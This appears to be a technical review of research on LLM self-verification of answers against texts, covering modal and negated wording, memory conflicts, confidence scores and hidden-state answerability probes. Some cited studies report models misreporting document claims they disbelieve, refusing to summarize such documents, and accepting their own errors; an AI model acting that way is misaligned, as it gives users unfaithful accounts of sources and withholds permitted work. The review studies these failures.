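| First text | Correct label | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Entailment | 100% | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| After "We are happy that" and similar | Entailment | 100% | 72% | 32% | 100% |
| After "I hope" and similar | Neutral | 3% | 40% | 65% | 100% |
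| With "allegedly" and similar | Neutral | 38% | 9% | 9% | 100% |

GPT-4 labelled every plain statement correctly but almost always answered as if "I hope" were absent. Given a sentence expressing hope that the princess had given birth, it concluded that someone had. This is the same mistake, in NLI form, as answering "women's rights" to a text with "might". LLaMA 2's 65% is less impressive than it looks, because the model also labelled 61% of the plain statements neutral.

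These results suggest that phrasing a question as NLI is not enough to make a model notice such words, though it may still help. The 2023 study didn't ask about the same sentences in both forms, and verbs like "hope" and adverbs like "allegedly" may cause different problems from "might" and "if". Its prompt also asked for one of three labels, whereas the check asks whether a text contains evidence. A text saying that something might have happened could count as weak evidence that it did, so the check's wording may make a mistaken "yes" more likely.

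In the 2023 study, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the "I hope" sentences from 40% to 99% but lowered its accuracy on the plain statements from 53% to 7%, because the model began labelling nearly everything neutral. A test containing only the "I hope" sentences would have made step-by-step reasoning look like an almost perfect remedy.

Basmov and colleagues also read 55 of the model's written explanations, and in 23.6% of them the model reached the correct label through faulty reasoning. In one example, the first text was that, according to a report, every alien had used some quarters, and the second was that every alien had used coins. The correct label is neutral, since a report can be false. The model chose neutral, but its explanation was that the second text did not specify which coins.

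The March 2023 version of GPT-4 tended to answer "neutral" and got 70% of the adverb pairs right, while the June version tended to answer "entailment" and got 38%. Updating a model can therefore change how strict a check is, even if the prompt stays the same.

### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the two-step check on modal, conditional or negated texts. Newer work has examined the skills that the check depends on, with mixed results.

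The closest test is by Hasan and colleagues, who gave 29 models questions about "might", "probably" and "must". "Savir is probably going to be at the party" implies that Savir might be there, but "might" does not imply "probably", and "probably" does not imply "certain". The table leaves out questions that contained a negation of their own, such as "Is it false that...?", since an evidence check would not normally have one.

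| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0% | 99.3% |

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did very well on both valid and invalid inferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too lenient and GPT-5.4-mini was too strict. The small Gemma 4 E2B accepted fewer than half of the valid inferences, but it would have ranked first if the test had included only invalid ones.

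Hasan and colleagues report a worse overall result, with only nine of the 29 models above chance on the floor. That figure includes the negated questions, some wordings of which were hard even for strong models. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 21% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement, so part of this drop reflects an ambiguous question. A reversed evidence check should avoid such phrasing.

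The models in that test answered directly, with step-by-step reasoning turned off wherever possible, which may matter a great deal. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) set problems in modal logic, the formal study of necessity and possibility. Each pair of problems had the same premises and conclusion but different rules about possible worlds, which made the correct answers opposite. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% when answering directly and 88.1% with the same prompts and its reasoning mode turned on. Because the answers within each pair were opposite, a general shift towards one reply could not have produced the higher score, though it could have produced the 2023 gain on the "I hope" sentences. Formal problems differ greatly from a sentence about the Zogloxians, but the result suggests that a current model should run the check with reasoning turned on.

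Models also react to the wording of a claim in ordinary language. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented false facts in 19 ways to open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They asked about both the true and the false answer, for instance whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. To guard against a tendency to answer "no", they counted a model as accepting the claim only if its two answers were consistent. Across the 16 models in the final analysis, "The capital of France might be London" and counterfactual conditionals were both significantly less persuasive than average.

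All of these claims contradicted the models' stored knowledge, which may account for much of the rejection. It can't account for the differences between wordings, because the facts stayed the same. The word "might" must have influenced the models to some extent, though the ranking does not show that they would abstain on a question about the sentence. In a different setting, *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never granted access based on a note that someone was "probably" an administrator, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 40% of cases.

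Models still make errors when the negation is in the question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be correct, but the models often still answered "Madrid". Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The six open models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they had been more confident in it.

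Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four of the open models and found that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favored alternative, such as Paris. If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it. The 2023 models' success with simple negation in a *context* is therefore weak evidence of how well models handle negated questions.

The NLI form could have an advantage here. Combining the question with the answer "Madrid" gives the statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". A context that names Madrid as the capital contradicts this statement, so the check would no longer depend on the model suppressing a familiar answer. Yoon and colleagues did not test such a check.

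## When the model already knows the answer

An evidence check should test whether the text supports an answer, but a model's output may instead reflect whether it would label the answer true without the text. Both tests give "yes" when the text correctly states the answer. The table shows two situations in which their results differ, again for the question "What is the currency of Germany now?"

| Context | First answer | Reply from the text | Reply from belief | Effect of replying from belief |
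|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany has sixteen federal states. | The euro | No | Yes | An unsupported answer stands |
| The Deutsche Mark is the currency of Germany now. | The Deutsche Mark | Yes | No | False abstention |

Accepting "the euro" lowers r, the share of answers to unanswerable questions that the check rejects. Rejecting "the Deutsche Mark" raises f, the share of correct answers that the check rejects. An unsupported answer does little harm while the model's memory is right, but the user can't tell when that memory is out of date. A false abstention keeps the user from seeing an answer that is in the text.

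Basmov and colleagues' format filter would have blocked the answer "the euro" when the text was the sentence about federal states, but not when the text was "The euro may be the currency of Germany now".

### Remembered statements that pass as entailed

Models often add facts from their training to those in a text they are given. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 facts from a Wikipedia article and asked about its topic "with this information". With 30 or more facts, about a third of the sentences in the replies did not follow from the facts provided. Given four facts about the Boeing 717, for example, GPT-4o added that it can carry 117 passengers. The prompt did not forbid outside knowledge, so a stricter one should produce fewer additions, but a check still has to catch the rest.

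Putting the check in NLI form does not make it independent of memory. The early evidence comes from McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, who tested GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 65B and Google's PaLM 540B, all long since replaced. Their main test had three steps:

1. Ask the model whether a hypothesis is true, false or unknown, without showing a premise.
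2. Take a premise that mentions the same people or things, and replace what it says about them with something random.
3. Ask the model whether the new premise entails the hypothesis.

One original premise was "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The random version, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not entail it. Nearly every "entailment" verdict in step 3 was therefore a mistake, although a manual inspection found that about 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by accident.

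GPT-3.5 gave that verdict for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had called true and for 18.8% of the others. All three models gave it about twice as often for hypotheses they had called true. When McKenna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "ignore the veracity of these statements", the figures fell only to 39.0% and 17.6%. The instruction made the model slightly stricter with both groups, but memory influenced it as much as before.

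With the original premises, memorized facts caused both false positives and false negatives. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", but a model that has memorized the purchase may label it as entailed. "Apple bought Samsung" does entail "Apple owns Samsung", but a model may label it as not entailed because the conclusion is false. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where memorized facts favored the right label and 10.8 where they favored the wrong one.

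### Stated answers that the model disbelieves

A much newer study concentrates on texts that contradict the model. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim. In one document, a large international study has proved that the MMR vaccine causes autism, while its twin reports a conclusion that the model agrees with. Both versions have the same sober, institutional style, so a model can't dismiss one of them for looking unreliable. The main measure is a difference between two shares:

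gap = claims reported faithfully when the model agrees − claims reported faithfully when it disagrees.

Zahraei and colleagues used four formats, in which the models summarized the document, answered a question about its conclusion, gave an NLI label, or copied out the conclusion. The NLI format closely resembles an evidence check, because the models had to judge whether the document supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither, "based ONLY on what the document states". The right label was always "support", and either of the others would amount to a "no" in two-step self-verification. The NLI gap therefore estimates how much more often a check would reject a stated answer because it conflicts with the model's prior beliefs.

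The table gives the gap in percentage points for six of the 22 models.

| Model | Summary | Question answering | NLI | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 29.2 | 37.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 19.8 | 2.9 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 2.7 |

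Zahraei and colleagues conclude that NLI widens the gap because it does not let the model hedge. The gap was larger with NLI on average, but it was larger than the question-answering gap for only 13 of the 22 models. The evidence that NLI does not remove the problem is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the problem worse. The results also cover only claims that the document states, so they do not measure how often a model accepts a true claim that the document omits.

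The subject of the claim affected the NLI gap more than the format did. Across the 19 open models, the gap averaged 33.0 points for health misinformation, social stereotypes and similar claims, 13.2 for facts and mathematics, and 0.8 for contested questions on which the models had no firm belief. Part of the 33.0-point gap comes from models avoiding repeating harmful claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused to summarize documents containing such claims 46.6% of the time.

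For ordinary factual questions, 13.2 points is the more relevant figure. Adding it to the 17.5% of correct answers that Chen and colleagues' NLI model rejected would bring f to about 31%. r/f would then fall from 4.5 to 2.6, making it much harder for the check to raise accuracy. This rough estimate applies only to texts that contradict the model.

### Copying an answer and judging it

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that the effect of a conflict between a text and a model's existing answer depends on how the model has to use the text. To establish each model's existing answers, they asked each question in several ways and kept only consistent answers. Then they supplied passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that boulders from an asteroid carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible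 passage attributed the grooves to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

The models copied sentences from a passage about equally well whether or not it contradicted what they already knew. But every model did worse on contradictory passages when it had to answer from the passage alone, which usually took some paraphrasing or inference. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, scored about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with what it knew.

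GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake. On questions it was supposed to answer from memory, ignoring the passage, its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed and 33.7% when the passage contained a plausible contradiction. The model therefore had difficulty keeping the two sources apart, whichever one the task called for, rather than simply favoring its memory.

This difference between tasks is a problem for two-step self-verification, because the model first extracts words from the text and then judges them. Llama 3.1 70B copied conclusions it disagreed with almost as reliably as other conclusions, with a gap of 2.5 points, but its gap on NLI was 36.8 points. A model like this could correctly extract "the Deutsche Mark" and then reject it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose gap was widest when copying, would more often fail at the extraction step.

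A model that grades other models' answers can also rely on what it already knows instead of the passage. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of people on 50 examples. In one, the passage claimed that a toothache can be treated at home and recommended motor oil. A model's reply repeated this and matched the reference answer, "Yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people, and 0.90 among the people. A study that uses a model to score answers may therefore penalize a check for following the passage.

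### The part played by alignment training

Zahraei and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They followed two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, through three stages of this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The last stage rewards answers that a program can verify. The figures show the gap after each stage, in order.

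| Model | Summary | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 → 26.1 → 23.2 | 28.2 → 31.4 → 30.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 → 31.2 → 31.4 | 34.1 → 37.5 → 37.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 → 11.3 → 11.6 | 1.4 → 5.8 → 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 → 24.7 → 21.0 | 3.7 → 22.8 → 20.5 |

In the summaries, the gap grew most during DPO for every model. The proposed explanation is that the preference pairs teach models to treat a faithful summary of a harmful claim as a bad response. The NLI results fit this explanation less well because, although OLMo 3 32B followed the same pattern, both Tulu models already had most of their NLI gap before DPO.

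To test the role of safety training, Zahraei and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model with and without safety examples. Leaving them out reduced the summary gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety-related claims, but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 on facts and mathematics. Safety examples therefore explain part of the gap on safety-related claims but none of the gap on facts and mathematics, which the researchers attribute mainly to the model's own knowledge. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of DPO as a method from that of the preference data used.

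Asking for step-by-step reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. It widened the summary gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B, though it narrowed the gap from 31.4 to 26.5 for the final Tulu 3 70B. Reasoning that helps the model detect the word "might" during a check could also give it more opportunity to generate arguments against the text.

### Verdicts without the evidence

The other error, accepting what the text does not support, is easier to study by removing the evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Each claim came with a packet of short passages, and the possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information". One version of the packet mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages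 written for other claims. The other contained only the unrelated passages, so a system should normally have answered "not enough information".

They compared a single reading by one model with a procedure they call a Tribunal. Two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the packet. An auditor then judges what the quotations establish without knowing who proposed each one or why. Fixed rules turn the accepted quotations into a verdict, or into an abstention if there are none.

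| Procedure | Correct with the evidence, of 300 | Verdicts without it, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, single reading | 186 | 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, single reading | 156 | 21 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 38 |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 153 | 25 |

"Verdicts" in the last column means any reply other than "not enough information". The larger model gave half as many of these as the smaller one, but it also declined more often when the evidence was there. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences without naming the men. Fact-checkers had labelled the claim "supported", and the 9B model accepted it, but the 27B model did not. The larger model applied a stricter standard of support, and Pavlíček and colleagues caution that they developed the prompt with the smaller one.

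Adding roles did not help much either. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the same model got right in a single reading. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one and the single reading otherwise gave 195 correct verdicts. Asking the 9B model five times and taking the majority gave 196 with similar compute. A larger auditor, or one from another model family, did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable.

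Without the evidence, 63% of the 9B model's verdicts and 81% of the 27B model's matched the fact-checkers' label, compared with about 35% expected from guessing between "supported" and "refuted". Some of these verdicts probably came from memory, but others may have come from an unrelated passage that happened to bear on the claim. At most 43 of the 9B model's 300 verdicts in this test, or 14%, were therefore driven by memory. This limit covers all the claims together, many of them obscure, and the rate could be much higher for facts as familiar as Germany's currency.

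### Verifying from memory and from supplied reasoning

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, compared verification with and without a text on 1,000 medical exam questions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judged each of the 3,996 answer options separately as true, false or unknown. In one condition, they used only their memory. In another, they had to rely on a supplied chain of reasoning, which the dataset's creators had built from a medical knowledge graph (a network of facts and the relations between them). In a third, they first wrote their own reasoning about the question and then judged the options against it.

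| Basis for the verdict | GPT-5.5: accuracy | GPT-5.5: "unknown" | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1: "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 87.8% | 2.1% | 84.3% | 0.3% |
| Supplied reasoning | 92.9% | 3.2% | 90.6% | 3.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 92.0% | 2.4% | 91.1% | 0.4% |

Ranjan and colleagues describe the rise in abstention with supplied reasoning as substantial, but both models still gave a definite verdict on more than 96% of the options. That may have been appropriate, because the supplied reasoning was designed to lead to the correct answer and could rule out the other options. The test included no reasoning that left the question open, so it can't show whether the models would have abstained when they should.

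The last row is a warning about how to interpret a check's accuracy. Reasoning that the model had written itself, with no outside source, supported verdicts about as accurate as the supplied reasoning did. A check can therefore score over 90% without any independent evidence, provided the model already knows the subject. (Most options are wrong, so answering "false" every time would score about 75%.)

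### Keeping memory out of the check

A model can't rely on memory to answer questions about invented entities such as the Zogloxians. Real documents are about real things, but a system could replace names in the text, question and answer with placeholders before running the check. McKenna and colleagues tried this with labels such as "location X". The score gap between pairs where memory helped and pairs where it misled the model shrank from 57.4 to 17.7 points for LLaMA and from 74.2 to 48.3 for GPT-3.5.

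Masking the names with placeholders lowered the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognized from 92.3% to 75.7%, so f would have risen from about 8% to 24%. Some of the original successes must have come from memory rather than reading. Without the names, the models also relied more on another shortcut. They were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to accept a random premise if its wording was rarer than that of the hypothesis. This shortcut often works in ordinary language because specific words, such as "sprint", are rarer than the general words they entail, such as "run".

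If a test needs real names, obscure ones are better. GPT-3.5 recognized 66.5% of true entailments when McKenna and colleagues substituted rarely mentioned people and places, but 55.3% with frequently mentioned ones.

Another option is to ask every test question without the text and remove those the model answers correctly. This prevents memory from inflating the score, though no study appears to have measured the size of that effect. Removing these questions could leave very few to test. When GPT-5.5 had to choose between true and false, it correctly judged 95.5% of the options in a second set of medical questions, MedQA, from memory alone. Removing familiar questions also hides how the check performs on them. Reporting results for familiar and unfamiliar questions separately would avoid this, and the method Sun and colleagues used to establish a model's beliefs could sort the questions.

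Requiring a quotation works in practice as well as in tests. A program can confirm that the quoted words are in the text without relying on the model's judgment. The sentence about sixteen federal states contains nothing to quote in support of "the euro", so a model that properly searches it for a quotation should abstain. But the program can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the answer. "The euro may be the currency of Germany now" would pass unless the model rejected it because of the word "may".

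An irrelevant quotation can pass too. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet without the evidence included a passage that traced an unrelated news story to "a prank website called React 365". The 9B Tribunal quoted this passage and labelled the claim refuted, while the 27B auditor rejected the quotation. Overall, the 9B Tribunal gave 38 verdicts without the evidence and a single reading gave 43, a difference that could be due to chance. The Tribunal differed from the single reading in several ways, so the effect of the quotations alone is unknown.

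Stronger instructions have mixed results. Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge or judgement. For claims the model disbelieved, the share of faithful summaries rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o but fell from 86.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 3 12B. Before the change, Gemma had often reported the claim accurately and added a separate note of disagreement, which counted as faithful. The new instruction prohibited such notes. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a contradictory passage made models more likely to answer from it, and that repetition worked at least as well as adding an explanation of why the passage was right.

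Retraining had a larger effect in one experiment. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage of Tulu 3 8B with pairs in which the faithful summary was preferred, and the summary gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether the retrained model became less safe or less capable.

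## Whether a model can judge its own answer

In two-step self-verification, the model checks whether the text supports its answer, whereas much of the research on self-judgement is about whether a model can tell if its answer is correct.

Asking whether the text supports an answer doesn't make the check reliable, even when the model relies on the text and not on its memory. The model may misread the text in the same way when it answers and when it checks. In the Venus example, a model that takes "rotation period" to mean the time for one orbit would answer 243 days. If it were then asked whether the text supports that answer, it would misread the same sentence again and reply "yes".

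### How shared errors weaken a check

Suppose 100 questions can't be answered because the passage for each says only that something *may* be true. The model misses "may" in 20 passages and answers anyway. If the check were run on all 100 passages, it would also miss "may" in 20. The check's usefulness depends on whether these are the same 20 passages.

The last column of the table assumes that the test also has 100 answerable questions, that the first step gets 85 of them right, and that the check rejects 10% of those correct answers.

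| Overlap between the errors | Passages misread both times | Wrong answers rejected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 4 | 16 of 20 (80%) | +3.75 points |
| Partial | 12 | 8 of 20 (40%) | −0.25 points |
| Complete | 20 | 0 of 20 (0%) | −4.25 points |

A test that gave the check a planted answer for each of the 100 passages would measure a rejection rate of 80% in all three cases. Planted answers, or answers from another model, can therefore make a check look much better than it is at catching the model's own errors. Chen and colleagues' 78.5% rejection rate has this limitation, because their NLI model checked answers from a separate question-answering model.

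*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for such overlap using medical images instead of texts. Six small open models answered questions about the images. In a fresh conversation, each model then received the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

All six models were also more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, although they were not told which model had produced an answer. Jin and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher for a model's own errors, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

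Hiding a model's wrong answer from it did not solve the problem. When asked the same question again, the models gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Dhuliawala and colleagues had more success hiding the draft, perhaps because their verification questions were narrower than the original question.

A narrower question also helped with the images. Jin and colleagues had the model answer again, turned any disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, and asked it without showing the model either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted and 12.1% of the correct ones. For the Venus passage, a similar question would be whether the 243 days refer to the planet's orbit or its rotation.

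The 71.0% figure probably overstates the problem for texts, because the models accepted far more wrong answers about medical images than about everyday images. The models' preference for their own errors is more likely to carry over to texts, because it was found by comparing sets of wrong answers that were given to the same kinds of questions.

This preference may simply reflect how plausible the errors seem to the model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a test in which a model judged wrong answers it had not written. The model changed 75% of the plausible answers, 93% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 99% of those that belonged to a different question. A model has already found its own errors plausible, so it may accept them more often even if it doesn't recognize them as its own.

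### The probability of "True" as a confidence score

A yes/no verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, used a finer measure, the probability that a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Five open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and then judged their own answers. If a and b are a model's raw scores for "True" and "False" as the next word, its confidence is

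P(True) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

The extra prompt is only worthwhile if it improves on what the answering step already provides. Phalod compared it with two measures based on the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer option. LL-SUM adds the logarithms of these probabilities. LL-AVG divides that sum by the number of tokens, so that long options are not at a disadvantage. Both measures convert the options' scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and use the chosen option's probability as the confidence.

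The main results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means wrong answers tend to get the higher confidence. Suppose three correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

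| Dataset | Model | LL-AVG | P(True) | LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| | Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| | Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
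| | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) was much better than LL-AVG for three of the five models. For Qwen-7B, the AUROC was 0.555 with LL-AVG and 0.886 with P(True). If Qwen-7B answered only the questions it was most confident about, and no more than 10% of those answers could be wrong, it could answer 46.3% of the questions using P(True) but less than 1% using LL-AVG.

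On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, P(True) did slightly better than LL-AVG for Qwen-7B and Phi-2. It did worse for the other three models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, whose score fell from 0.614 to 0.494. The wording of the check also mattered, since changing only its opening sentence raised Qwen-1.5B's score from 0.548 to 0.620.

The gains on ARC-Challenge are large partly because the baseline, LL-AVG, was close to chance there for every model. LL-SUM, a stronger competitor, beat P(True) for all five models on TruthfulQA without a second prompt, although it sometimes chose a different answer from the one P(True) assessed. DeepSeek's results are also hard to interpret, because it answered only 27.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, which is close to guessing. It may have scored so low because it was trained to reason at length and the test didn't let it.

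Phalod suggests that a model may notice when its reasoning was shaky but not when a fluent answer is false. This fits the problem of shared errors, since a misconception is likely to recur during the check. But the two datasets differ in several other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good yes/no verdicts either. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B's P(True) differed from its actual accuracy by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for LL-AVG. Choosing between "yes" and "no" sets the cutoff at 0.5, which may be the wrong cutoff even when the answers are well ranked.

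None of these questions came with a passage, so the models had to rely on what they learned in training. The results are direct evidence about whether a model can judge its own answer, but only indirect evidence about whether it can check that answer against a passage. A passage gives the model something to compare its answer with, but it may also contain the decoy that caused the error.

### Confidence and answerability

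*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* measured how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answer is correct and whether the question is answerable, using SelfAware, a collection that includes questions with no agreed answer. Simple classifiers trained on five models' confidence in their answers had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 for separating correct answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

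Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, scored 0.97 to 0.99 at recognizing unanswerable questions. Much of this performance came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier that saw only the words reached 0.87.

A harder test used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. The table gives the range of results across the five models for detecting those questions.

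| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words in the question alone | 0.59 |
| Hidden states | 0.69–0.78 |

P(True) did slightly worse than the words alone. Hidden states did better than anything in the models' output, but still left many errors.

In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B distinguished poorly between sound questions and those with false premises when instructed to point out false assumptions instead of answering. It objected to 74% of the questions with false premises, but also to 57% of the sound ones. When the instruction applied only to questions flagged as suspicious based on the model's hidden states, these figures fell to 42% and 14%. The model caught fewer false premises, but the ratio of justified to unjustified objection rates (the equivalent of r/f) rose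 from 1.3 to 3.

SelfAware and CREPE supply no passages, so "unanswerable" there does not mean that the answer is missing from a text. Two other studies gave the model a passage and examined its hidden states.

### Detecting missing answers from hidden states

Slobodkin and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each model and dataset on the hidden states from 800 questions with passages. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the hidden states by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The table shows F1 for recognizing unanswerable questions with the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. F1 here combines the share of unanswerable questions that the method finds with the share of its "unanswerable" labels that are right.

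| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that allows abstention | Hidden states, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |

The hidden states contained information about answerability that the model did not use when it answered. Removing this information from another model, Flan-UL2, lowered its F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 50.1 to 31.2, so the information does affect a model's output. But for Flan-T5, allowing abstention in the prompt worked about as well as reading the hidden states. The first step of two-step self-verification already allows abstention, so reading the hidden states may add less than the first column suggests.

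Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, developed a simpler detector and compared it with a prompt that allows abstention. It works as follows:

1. At each of several places in the model, average the hidden states for unanswerable questions and subtract the average for answerable ones. Each result is a direction, v.
2. Add each direction to the model's hidden states in turn, and keep the one that most increases the probability of the reply "unanswerable".
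3. For a new question and passage with hidden state h, compute the score h · v, after scaling v to length 1.
4. Label the question "unanswerable" if the score is above a threshold.

The table compares the two methods using the average of the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B: prompt | Llama 3 8B: direction | Gemma 3 12B: prompt | Gemma 3 12B: direction |
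|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| RepLiQA | 68.1 | 96.4 | 62.3 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | 75.1 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| MuSiQue | 69.6 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 |

The direction did far better than the prompt on RepLiQA, whose documents do not appear on the web, so the models could not have memorized them. Elsewhere its advantage was smaller, and with Gemma the prompt was slightly better on two datasets. A direction learned from one dataset also worked on the others, but usually needed a new threshold.

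When Lavi and colleagues added enough of the direction to change the models' behavior, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction is therefore more useful for detecting unanswerable questions than for forcing a model to abstain.

Both methods avoid a second prompt, but they require access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't offer for commercial models. They also can't catch a wrong answer to an answerable question, such as 243 days for Venus, and neither can a prompt that asks beforehand whether the text answers the question.

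### Giving the check to another model

If a model tends to repeat its own errors, another model may be a better checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared the two arrangements using 37 open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and questions of knowledge. They measured

gain = accuracy among accepted answers − accuracy among all answers.

Verification helped least when models checked their own answers and most when the verifier came from a different model family. Models accepted each other's errors more often when their solutions were more alike. Verification also helped less with factual questions than with mathematics and logic, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as answering the question.

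Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. When a current model reasons before it answers, the first step may already include much of the checking that the second prompt is meant to add.

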